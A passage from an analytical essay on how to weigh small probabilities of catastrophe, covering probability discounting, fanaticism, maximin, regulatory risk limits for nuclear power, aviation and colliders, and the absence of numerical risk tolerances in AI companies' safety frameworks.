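Rounding in this way can also lead someone to choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is (implausibly) just above 2%, and humanity will last a billion years unless a space program extends its life. Program A has a 3% chance of extending that to 2 billion years and a 2% chance of extending it to 5 billion. Program B has the same outcomes as A, except that in one event with a 1% chance, humanity lasts 2 billion years instead of 5 billion. B therefore has a 4% chance of 2 billion years and a 1% chance of 5 billion. Someone who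 ignores the 5-billion-year outcomes and rescales the remaining probabilities values A at 1.03 billion years and B at 1.04 billion, so they choose B, although A can't turn out worse.

### Many people who each round down

Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly destroy the Earth unless somebody deflects it. A million people each control one missile, which has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of working and costs a little to fire. If everyone fires, the chance that every missile fails is about 1 in 22,000. But if everyone uses Buffon's threshold, each person treats their own missile as useless, so nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly destroys the Earth.

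Kosonen, who uses a similar case without the numbers, thinks that people who discount small probabilities can avoid the disaster only by considering what the whole group can achieve. They might lower the threshold until the problem goes away, or treat everyone's choices as one large choice and round down only if the combined probability is small. Monton and Smith recommend combining probabilities in this way for one person's repeated choices. Otherwise, a driver who rounded the small chance of a fatal crash on each trip down to zero would never wear a seat belt.

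Pooling doesn't strengthen the mugger's case, because his victims' chances of being rewarded aren't independent. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so a million people who pay him are collectively no more likely to be rewarded than one. Pooling does strengthen the case for existential risk reduction, where many small contributions can add up. Kosonen concludes that discounting gives no good reason to neglect such work. If people should consider what the group can do, Shivani should count her contribution. If they shouldn't, discounting leads to disaster in cases like the asteroid, and nobody should do it.

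I find this mostly convincing, but the group's chance has to be large enough too. On Kosonen's assumptions, if the risk is 0.1%, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which Buffon would still ignore. If the risk is 2%, the same money lowers it by 1 in 5,000. That is twice Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so by his standard the work would be justified.

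Pooling also has an odd result. A follower of Buffon shouldn't fire the only missile available if it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone. But if a million other people are already firing such missiles, that person should join in, even though one more missile would then improve humanity's chances by less than one in 2 billion.

Similar trouble arises when victims, instead of rescuers, face the small probabilities. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, and everyone enjoys the excitement. The falling bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's risk is negligible. If each person rounds that risk to zero, the shot seems good for everyone in the crowd.

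### Splitting a risk into scenarios

The simplest form of discounting also depends on how finely someone describes the future. Someone using it lists the possible outcomes, removes those with probabilities below the threshold, and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. If the only outcomes listed are catastrophe at 2% and no catastrophe at 98%, Buffon's threshold removes neither, and the probabilities stay the same.

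Someone could divide the catastrophe into 1,000 equally likely scenarios that differ in date, place and cause. Each has a probability of 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, which is below the threshold. Striking out all 1,000 removes the whole 2%, and rescaling raises the chance of no catastrophe from 98% to 100%, even though only the description of the catastrophe has changed. With Condorcet's lower threshold, this takes about 2,900 scenarios. If the good futures were divided in the same way, no outcomes would be left.

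Time can be divided too. A constant risk of 2% a century is about 1 in 1.8 million a day, so a person who considers the risk one day at a time can round it down to zero every day. Buffon's own example has this flaw. A man who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day, and dismisses it every day, has dismissed a 3.6% chance of dying within a year.

The risk of extinction can still be rounded down to zero even if we treat equally good or bad outcomes as the same. Extinction on a Tuesday is slightly better than extinction the day before, because everyone gets an extra day, so the two count as different outcomes. The probability of extinction on each particular day can then be small enough to round down to zero, even if the total probability is not.

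*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better version, called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Splitting an outcome doesn't change the ranking, so it can't make the risk disappear. If extinction is the worst outcome and each slice is 1 in 10,000, a 2% risk becomes about 1.99%. Reducing the risk by one in a million still has essentially its full value, because the reduction falls outside the ignored slice.

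Kosonen adds that tail discounting might not exclude even a very small extinction risk. Some futures could be worse than extinction, for example if they contained enormous suffering. If those futures are likely enough to fill the worst-case tail that the method ignores, extinction falls outside that tail and still counts.

Repairing the ranking doesn't settle where the threshold should be. If the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference, an action just below it is worth nothing, while one that just reaches it is worth 820,000 lives, counting only people alive today. No threshold excludes all the gambles that bother people, either. If it is 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a million, someone whose values have no upper limit must still give up any certain good for an 11 in a million chance of a sufficiently greater one. A vague threshold would make the jump less abrupt, but people would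 still have to decide roughly where to put the threshold.

### Paying for nothing

Philosophers often test a decision rule by looking for a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes this as a situation where people end up paying for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew from the start what choices they would face.

Suppose a follower of Buffon owns a voucher that has a 99.99% chance of turning into a lottery ticket, and the ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $10 million. The voucher's chance of winning is slightly below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so its owner treats it as worthless. The ticket is at the threshold, so the owner values it at its full expected value of $1,000 and would pay $900 to swap the voucher for it. But in all but 1 case in 10,000, the voucher would have turned into the ticket anyway, so the $900 buys an extra 1 in 100 million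 chance of the prize, worth ten cents.

Kosonen considers a different money pump more serious. It works because adding an earlier stage of chance can push a probability below the threshold and reverse someone's preferences. Suppose a coin is tossed, and the follower of Buffon can choose either the lottery ticket or $500 in cash if it lands heads, but gets nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, choosing the ticket gives them a 1 in 20,000 chance of the prize, which they ignore, so they prefer the cash. After heads, the ticket again has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and they prefer it. If they start with the ticket plan, they will pay $10 to switch to cash and, after heads, another $10 to switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, they end up worse off than if they had refused to trade.

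People who foresee this could refuse the first trade, or make a plan and stick to it. But sticking to the cash plan means taking $500 after heads instead of a ticket they value at $1,000. Kosonen examines several such policies and finds that each one either fails in some version of the money pump or has unacceptable results elsewhere. She reaches the same conclusion in a later article, *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024). She also acknowledges that people who go by expected value, with no upper limit on how much they value outcomes, are vulnerable to other money pumps.

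Nobody is likely to swindle a government this way, but the reversal could still do harm. Suppose a safety measure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe if a certain warning sign appears, and the sign has a 50% chance of appearing. A government that uses Buffon's threshold won't prepare the measure in advance, because the overall chance that it prevents the catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. If the sign appears, that chance rises to 1 in 10,000, and the government will wish it had prepared the measure.

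### The devil's tickets

Fanatics have problems too, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that there is no comfortable position between fanaticism and discounting. They imagine a person on their deathbed to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That looks like a wonderful deal. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps going, multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 each time. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and they die that night.

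Each trade seems better than keeping the current ticket, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. After 3,910 trades, the chance of surviving the night has fallen to 2%. Buffon's rule offers little protection, because a person who follows it refuses only after 9,205 trades, when their chance of surviving is 1 in 10,000.

In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis replaces years of life with the lives of other people, so that each trade multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.99. This answers the objection that nobody needs 10^50,000 years of life, because it is harder to say that additional lives stop mattering at some point.

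Beckstead and Thomas prove that the problem is general. Every way of valuing gambles has at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. For any certain gain and any tiny probability, there is some finite gain so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point, a slight fall in the probability of a gain outweighs any finite increase in its size.
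- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method, starting with any gain that is certain. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the gain always makup for a slightly lower probability, so a person can improve their position by trading. A finite number of these trades can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If betterness is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain gain, so recklessness follows.

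Timidity can also make a person's choice depend on distant events that they can't influence. Suppose option A gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and option B a 9.9% chance of saving 1,001,000. In some case like this, a timid person won't prefer B. Both options include a 9.9% chance of saving 1,000 people. Now imagine that those people live in a distant galaxy, and that their chance depends entirely on a stranger there who is trying to rescue them. The person choosing then decides only whether to add a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 lives or a 9.9% chance of saving a million, so B is obviously better. The timid person would agree if the stranger weren't trying to rescue anyone, but doesn't when the stranger is.

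Reckless people must value a St. Petersburg game with prizes in years of life more highly than any result it could produce. They also become obsessed with infinite rewards, because if a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward beats a certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but still spend nearly everything looking for it instead of building a utopia.

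Some philosophers think people should handle uncertainty about ethics as they handle uncertainty about facts, weighting each ethical theory by their credence in it. Someone who gives a reckless theory any credence then ends up reckless, because the enormous values it assigns outweigh its low probability. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be an objection to weighting theories this way rather than a reason to be reckless.

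### A defense of fanaticism and a reply

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. His main argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching or exceeding each level of success is at least as high, and is higher for some level. Almost everyone agrees that the dominant option is better.

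*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) reconstructs Wilkinson's argument in three steps. The first supposes that fanaticism is false, so that some safe option is at least as good as a gamble on a tiny chance of something vastly better. The second adds a fixed amount of value from the distant past, such as a million happy lives in ancient Egypt. Since the choice doesn't affect those lives, they shouldn't change which option is better. In the third, the person choosing doesn't know how much value the past contained. Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is less well known. With the right kind of uncertainty about the past, the gamble plus the past stochastically dominates the safe option plus the past, so the gamble is better overall.

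The last step is to imagine that the person spends years researching the Indus Valley. Whatever they discover, they will then know how much value the past contained and will conclude that the gamble is not better. They know this before they start, yet they must prefer the gamble until they learn the answer. Wilkinson thinks it is more absurd to hold a view that you know any answer would overturn than to be a fanatic.

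Russell replies that fanatics have to hold such views too. If fanaticism is true, some games, like St. Petersburg, are better than any of their own results. If two separate games of this kind are identical except that every prize in the second is slightly larger, the second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But once the second game has been played, its prize is a finite amount, which is worse than the unplayed first game. Whatever the result, a fanatic will conclude that the second game was not better. If we keep stochastic dominance, the principle that Wilkinson used to defend fanaticism therefore refutes it.

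Russell doesn't claim to have shown that fanaticism is false. If the principle applies only to questions with finitely many possible answers, it no longer refutes fanaticism. A related principle, together with several other plausible assumptions, then supports fanaticism about gains or about losses. He thinks every consistent position is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. That seems right, so people making decisions about existential risk can't wait for the dispute to end.

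### Three ways to limit huge values

The most orthodox way to avoid fanaticism is to cap utility. Suppose the utility of saving *N* lives is *N*/(*N* + 10 trillion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving a billion people for certain is worth about 0.0001. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk, which has about a 10⁻²² chance of saving 10⁵² lives once his 1% is included, is worth only 10⁻²². The cap barely affects the value of saving far fewer than 10 trillion lives. Counting only people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction from 2.0% to 1.9% is still worth about the same as saving 8.2 million people for certain.

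The ceiling has drawbacks. With this formula, saving 10¹⁸ lives for certain is better than a 99.99% chance of saving a trillion times as many. The ceiling can also lead us to favor long shots again. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe an equally happy past but can't rule out that earlier generations faked the records. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An act that helps a few people only if the records were faked may then be better than one that helps everyone alive if the records are true.

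Tarsney proposes to keep stochastic dominance and drop the requirement to maximize expected value. People who care about the total value in the world are very unsure how much value there is elsewhere, and Tarsney proves that with enough of this background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value becomes dominant. Without the uncertainty, the proposal seems far too permissive. For example, if one option saves one life for certain and another has a 2% chance of saving 100, neither dominates, because the first has a higher chance of saving at least one life and the second has a higher chance of saving 100.

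The amount of background uncertainty needed depends on the gamble. If that uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, a peaked curve with fairly thick tails, the 2% gamble becomes dominant once the average error is about 62 lives. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 million lives has the same expected value but needs an average error of about 1.25 million lives. Anyone who thinks about the whole universe is much more uncertain than that, so they would have to take either gamble. Even their uncertainty may be too small to require taking extremely small chances of astronomical gains, so they may refuse those gambles.

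This draws the line roughly where people want it without requiring a threshold, though the result depends on how uncertain someone is about distant events. Russell notes that the theory also doesn't rule out fanatical choices. Under the theory, accepting and refusing the mugger's offer are incomparable, so neither is a mistake.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks expected value works well for ordinary stakes but breaks down when the values become huge, so we shouldn't trust its results there. This view avoids having to choose among the strange theories, but it leaves open where the breakdown begins. Expected value should still work for a 0.1-point cut in the risk to 8.2 billion people, since the calculation uses a probability of 1 in 1,000 and counts only people who already exist.

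### Which disputes matter at 2%

How much any of this matters depends on the probability at issue in a particular decision.

| Probability at issue | Size | Does Buffon count it? | Does Condorcet? | Does Monton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | 1 in 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cut that Shulman and Thornley expect from $400 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cut that would justify $10 billion for AI safety, on their harsh assumptions | 1 in 65,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
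| Shivani's $10,000 gift, if the risk is 2% | 1 in 500 million | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point | 1 in 10²⁰ | No | No | No |

A government considering a large program against a 2% risk can ignore nearly all of this debate. The probabilities are far above any proposed threshold, and the benefits to the country's living citizens may justify the cost, so the government doesn't have to multiply a tiny chance by an astronomical number of future lives. The warning about splitting still applies, because officials could make the risk seem negligible by considering it one year, one cause or one agency at a time.

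The dispute about making a difference matters in practice to individual donors and researchers, because a 2% risk may be important even when any one person's effect on it falls below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. But rounding down looks least reasonable in these cases. If everyone reasoned this way, no one would fire their missiles at the asteroid. A donor can reject rounding down without being a fanatic, since an ordinary number of lives is enough to justify the gift.

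Fanaticism becomes a serious issue when the case for acting depends on a minute chance of securing a vast future. Tarsney (2022) found that, on some plausible views of the world, the advantage of trying to improve the far future depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains. Suppose someone thinks the risk is one in a million but wants to spend as much on it as others would spend on a 2% risk, because trillions of lives might follow. That person has to take a position on the devil's tickets. Someone with a 2% estimate usually doesn't, unless they claim that their own tiny effect on the risk outweighs every other good they could do.

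## Should a small chance of catastrophe be treated as a certainty?

Some people round a small chance of catastrophe up to 100%. The best-known example is Dick Cheney. In November 2001, when he was US vice president, the director of the CIA told him that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". The journalist Ron Suskind recounted this in a book and read the passage aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. The worry had some basis, as London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* mentions an informant's report that the scientists' organization had once offered to help Libya build a bomb.

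Cheney proposed acting as if a 1% threat were certain, without claiming that its probability was really 100%. His doctrine therefore differs from raising an estimate to allow for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration didn't respond to every 1% threat as if it were certain.

Treating a 2% risk as certain overstates the expected loss by a factor of fifty. The cyclist with the $600 bicycle has an expected loss of $12, but would pay up to $600 for a perfect lock if they treated the theft as certain. Overstating the loss does no harm when protection is cheap. A perfect lock that costs $6 is worth buying whenever the chance of theft is above 1%, so the cyclist should buy it at either 2% or 100%. An $18 lock is worth buying only above 3%, so a cyclist who treats a 2% risk as certain would buy it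 by mistake.

ABC News' *Who's Counting* notes that a probability below 1% can sometimes justify action. If a nuclear bomb in a city would kill 500,000 people, a 1% chance of such an attack means 5,000 expected deaths, more than the September 11 attacks caused. Cheney could have defended an enormous response on that basis without pretending the threat was certain.

The doctrine cannot guide a decision when acting and not acting both risk catastrophe. Suppose officials see a 2% chance that a hostile country is about to launch a nuclear attack that only an immediate strike would prevent, and a 2% chance that the strike would itself start a nuclear war. Treating both as certain would require them both to strike and not to strike. The same problem arises with AI. Aaronson thought the AI race was about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, so the doctrine would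 require both continuing the race and stopping it.

### Neglecting probability

Cheney adopted his rule deliberately, but many people do something similar without noticing. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. In one experiment it describes, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. Other participants, who faced a painful but harmless electric shock instead, would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

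Kahneman and Tversky's formula, based on gambles with money, gives a 2% chance of loss a weight of about 6%. The shock experiment suggests that fear can inflate a small chance far more, although the participants only imagined the shocks and the payments.

Sunstein tested the idea by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the average was $71 for a risk of 1 in a million and $194 for 1 in 100,000. When he described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $133 and $241. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. The difference between those increases wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment supports his theory only weakly. It is stronger evidence that even educated people respond too little to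 differences between small probabilities.

People can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as zero. In another study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 1 in 4 million. He thinks governments should neither dismiss small risks nor overreact to them, because they act for large populations. A risk of 1 in 500,000 may not be worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die.

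### Choosing the least bad worst case

The precautionary principle is similar to Cheney's rule but more careful. In its mildest form, it means that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it, which almost nobody disputes. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. One way to make the principle precise is the maximin rule, under which a person chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

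The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know how likely each result is, the second option looks wiser. If you know that the chance of the bullet is 1 in 10 million, the first may be better, because valuing a life at $14.2 million puts the cost of that risk at $1.42, which is less than the extra $50 you stand to gain.

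Gardiner takes his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face hardly acceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, so that people need not guard against every disaster they can imagine.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers whether governments should follow this advice. Knightian uncertainty means that people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. One objection he discusses is that Gardiner's conditions make the rule almost trivial, because everyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but real precautions usually cost a lot. He imagines a society that faces many catastrophic hazards of unknown probability,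 as well as others that are very bad but not catastrophic and up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the catastrophic hazards and have nothing left for the likely ones.

Sunstein would use the rule when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution doesn't require giving up too much. He doubts that AI meets the last two conditions, because removing its worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Yet he ends by supporting strong protection against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he accepts that this may produce too many precautions. These positions are compatible if "strong" protection stops well short of eliminating the worst case, but he gives no way to decide how much protection is enough.

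A person with a 2% estimate has less need of maximin, because they have a probability. Sunstein himself uses a 2% risk of catastrophic harm as an example of a case that isn't Knightian uncertainty. If they distrust the number, they may prefer a range, such as 1% to 5%, which is often enough to make a decision. If the chance of theft lies somewhere in that range, the cyclist's expected loss is between $6 and $30. A perfect lock is then worth buying at $5 but not at $40, and the cyclist needs a more precise estimate only if the price is between $6 and $30.

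Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but gives four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, he says, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favor removing the worst case, either because it is very bad and fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters. A 2% risk of existential catastrophe belongs with these two. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where extremely bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones.

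Maximin also can't help when the worst case is the same under every option. Humanity might die out because it built advanced AI, or because it didn't and then failed to stop a pandemic that AI could have prevented. If both are possible, extinction is the worst case whether or not humanity builds AI, and the only way to choose is to compare how likely extinction is under each option.

### The pill experiment

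Some people say they would refuse a deadly gamble however good the odds. In February 1998 the economist Olivier Chanel emailed the members of a French research center in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was lethal. He asked whether they would swallow one if they would receive a million francs (about €152,000) for surviving. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports that 33 of the 64 people who replied said no. In 2009, 77 of 120 refused a similar offer.

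By the usual method of valuing lives, the people who refused money for a one-in-a-billion risk of death valued their own lives at more than €152 trillion, about seven times what the whole world produced in a year. At $5.5 million per life, accepting that risk would be worth about half a cent. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since most of the participants had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. But the choice was hypothetical, so no one faced the risk or received any money.

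Of the 57 people who answered both times, 12 changed from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had children in between. One of these parents didn't want to add any risk, however tiny, that could hurt the children. Another person switched to yes after reflecting that everyday life involved much bigger risks for much smaller rewards. That person had a point, because if an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 in 100, the average American runs a one-in-a-billion risk from cars roughly every four minutes.

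Expected utility theory can explain a refusal at one in a billion if the person is sufficiently averse to risk. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, found utility functions that do this while keeping the value of a life between $1.7 million and $7 million. The theory can't explain the participants who said they would refuse at any odds. Let *l* be the value of staying alive, *r* the reward and *p* the chance of picking the lethal pill. The expected utility of accepting is

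*p* *u*(*r*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*l* + *r*).

As the pile of pills grows, *p* approaches zero and this sum approaches *u*(*l* + *r*), the utility of being alive and richer. Since that is greater than *u*(*l*), accepting is the better choice once the pile is large enough. The proof works for any amount of risk aversion, provided that death isn't infinitely bad.

Blasco and Chichilnisky use a different rule, which gives weight λ to expected value and 1 − λ to the catastrophic outcome, no matter how unlikely it is. As *p* approaches zero, the value of accepting approaches λ*l* + *r* instead of *l* + *r*. If a life is worth $3 million and the reward is $220,000, someone who gives the catastrophe more than about 7% of the weight will refuse however small *p* is. Chanel and Chichilnisky describe the rule as similar to a mixture of expected utility and maximin.

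The rule describes these refusals well, but it is a poor guide to action because it works only if refusing carries no risk of death. Someone who turns down the pill could still die in an accident on the way home. When both choices could lead to death, the extra weight on death no longer counts against the pill, and the choice depends on expected value. The same is true of existential catastrophe. A person can feel that no gain would justify any chance of it, but no policy reduces that chance to zero.

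### Limits on risk in other industries

Regulators often take a third approach: they set a maximum probability for an accident and require companies to stay below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it expects operators to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

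No manufacturer could test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If a system and its backup fail independently, each about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Nuclear engineers use the same method on a larger scale, tracing how combinations of broken pumps, valves and power supplies could lead to an accident.

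The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and may melt. A 2% risk of existential catastrophe per century is about 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the benchmark. Core damage is also far less serious than existential catastrophe. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, with no confirmed deaths from radiation. A 2% risk of extinction per century means more than 1.6 million expected deaths a year among people alive today.

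The next table converts the 2% risk into the units each limit uses. The nuclear waste figures come from British rules cited by Kent (2003) in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

| What the limit covers | Limit | How many times higher a risk of 2% a century is |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at an American reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 2 |
| Death from a British nuclear plant, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 2 |
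| Death from a British nuclear plant, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million per plant-year | 200 |
| Serious harm to health from a British nuclear waste site | 1 in 100,000 per year | 20 |
| Failure that prevents an American aircraft from landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 23 |

These limits apply to one plant, site or aircraft, whereas the 2% covers the whole world. About 440 reactors operate worldwide, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be one such accident every 23 years on average. Governments can tolerate that because they can still learn from one accident how to avoid the next.

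### Kent and the colliders

Kent asked what limit would be consistent with these rules if an accident could kill everyone. He was responding to safety reports on the Brookhaven collider, one of which put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life. With a population of 6 billion, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Another group of physicists had offered several bounds, the weakest of which, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. The group had written in an earlier draft that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent objected.

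Kent asked readers to suppose that the collider were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. No government would have approved it, he argued, so none should accept an equally bad gamble. Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the world's population is the ordinary way to calculate expected deaths. The head of a CERN safety panel called this "absurd", but Kent thought it would, if anything, understate the problem, since most people would rather lose 120 lives for certain than take a chance on losing everyone. He also stressed that the physicists had calculated upper limits, so the true risk could be zero.

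Kent derived his own limit from the rules for nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year, even if an accident would kill only about five people. An equally strict limit for an accident that kills 6 billion would be about a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count, and humanity could otherwise last as long as the Earth stays habitable, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

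The comparison with waste sites is the weak step. A rule may be strict because the industry can comply cheaply, so its strictness doesn't show that the government would spend any amount to be equally strict elsewhere. Chevalier's comparison with asteroid spending has the same problem in reverse. It may also be impossible to prove that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. If a safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100 billion to meet that limit.

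Some critics said Kent had left out the benefits of physics. He replied that benefits might justify a risk but couldn't make it negligible, as the public had been told it was. He conceded that stricter limits would delay or prevent some experiments. Some officials at the laboratories had discussed a more lenient "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent doubted that a natural risk could justify adding an artificial one, particularly when people might learn to deflect asteroids. The choice of test matters for colliders, but a 2% risk per century is about 200,000 times too high even for the asteroid test.

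### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She reported that he had decided to abandon the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

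Kent couldn't find any such calculation. The Los Alamos report on the question gave no probability. It argued that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

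Compton apparently never corrected the article, so Kent infers that he probably did say it and did consider three in a million about the most he could accept. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much risk Compton would accept during a world war than of how dangerous the test was. The article's account of how the decision was made is doubtful, because nobody had an estimate to compare with the limit. Kent recommends that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and that the people who assess the danger include experts with no stake in the result.

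### Numerical limits for AI

No comparable number applies to AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies and found that no company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. Almost every company scored below 10% on defining its tolerance, and Meta scored highest, at 22%. xAI came closest to giving a number. Its misuse policy concerns weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it attaches no probability to that level of harm. xAI set no tolerance at all for losing control of an AI system.

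Most companies rely on capability thresholds, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. When a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people will die because of it. However, the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work, so two models with the same abilities can carry very different risks.

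European rules let AI companies express risk in numbers but set no numerical limit. Companies can use the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that follow the code define what risk they accept and include a safety margin. They may express a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or call it "moderate" or "critical". In aviation, by contrast, the government sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

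The main reason for avoiding numbers is that nobody knows how to calculate them reliably. There are no failure rates for loss of control over AI, as there are for pumps and valves, and many different chains of events could lead to disaster. A precise figure might also create false confidence. Companies may also have a less respectable reason, which is that they would have to publicly defend any tolerance they published, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

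One proposal borrows from older industries and would require a developer to present a safety case, a structured argument that the probability of catastrophe stays below a set threshold while a model is in use. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and can't exclude dangers nobody has thought of. Numerical estimates are more realistic for narrower harms. Researchers have modeled nine kinds of cyberattack by dividing each into steps, estimating how often the attack would succeed without AI, and estimating how much AI changes each step.

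A numerical limit would also have to apply to the total risk. A model that poses 20 independent dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, could meet a 0.1% limit on each and still carry a total risk of about 2%. Some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with models already available, which has a similar weakness. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, these small increases could raise the risk more than tenfold after 25 releases.

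## How much risk is a great benefit worth?

The limits for reactors and aircraft don't rise when the benefits are larger. Aaronson's limit of 0.02 differs because he would accept that much risk only in return for a great benefit.

Suppose an action brings a gain *B* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive when

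*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

A cyclist could use this rule to set a fee for lending a bicycle. Suppose a neighbor wants to borrow the $600 bicycle and will pay when returning it, but there is a 2% chance that it never comes back. The fee has to be more than $600/49, or $12.24. Likewise, anyone who accepts at most a 2% risk of existential catastrophe is treating the catastrophe as 49 times as bad as the gain is good.

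### Aaronson's limit

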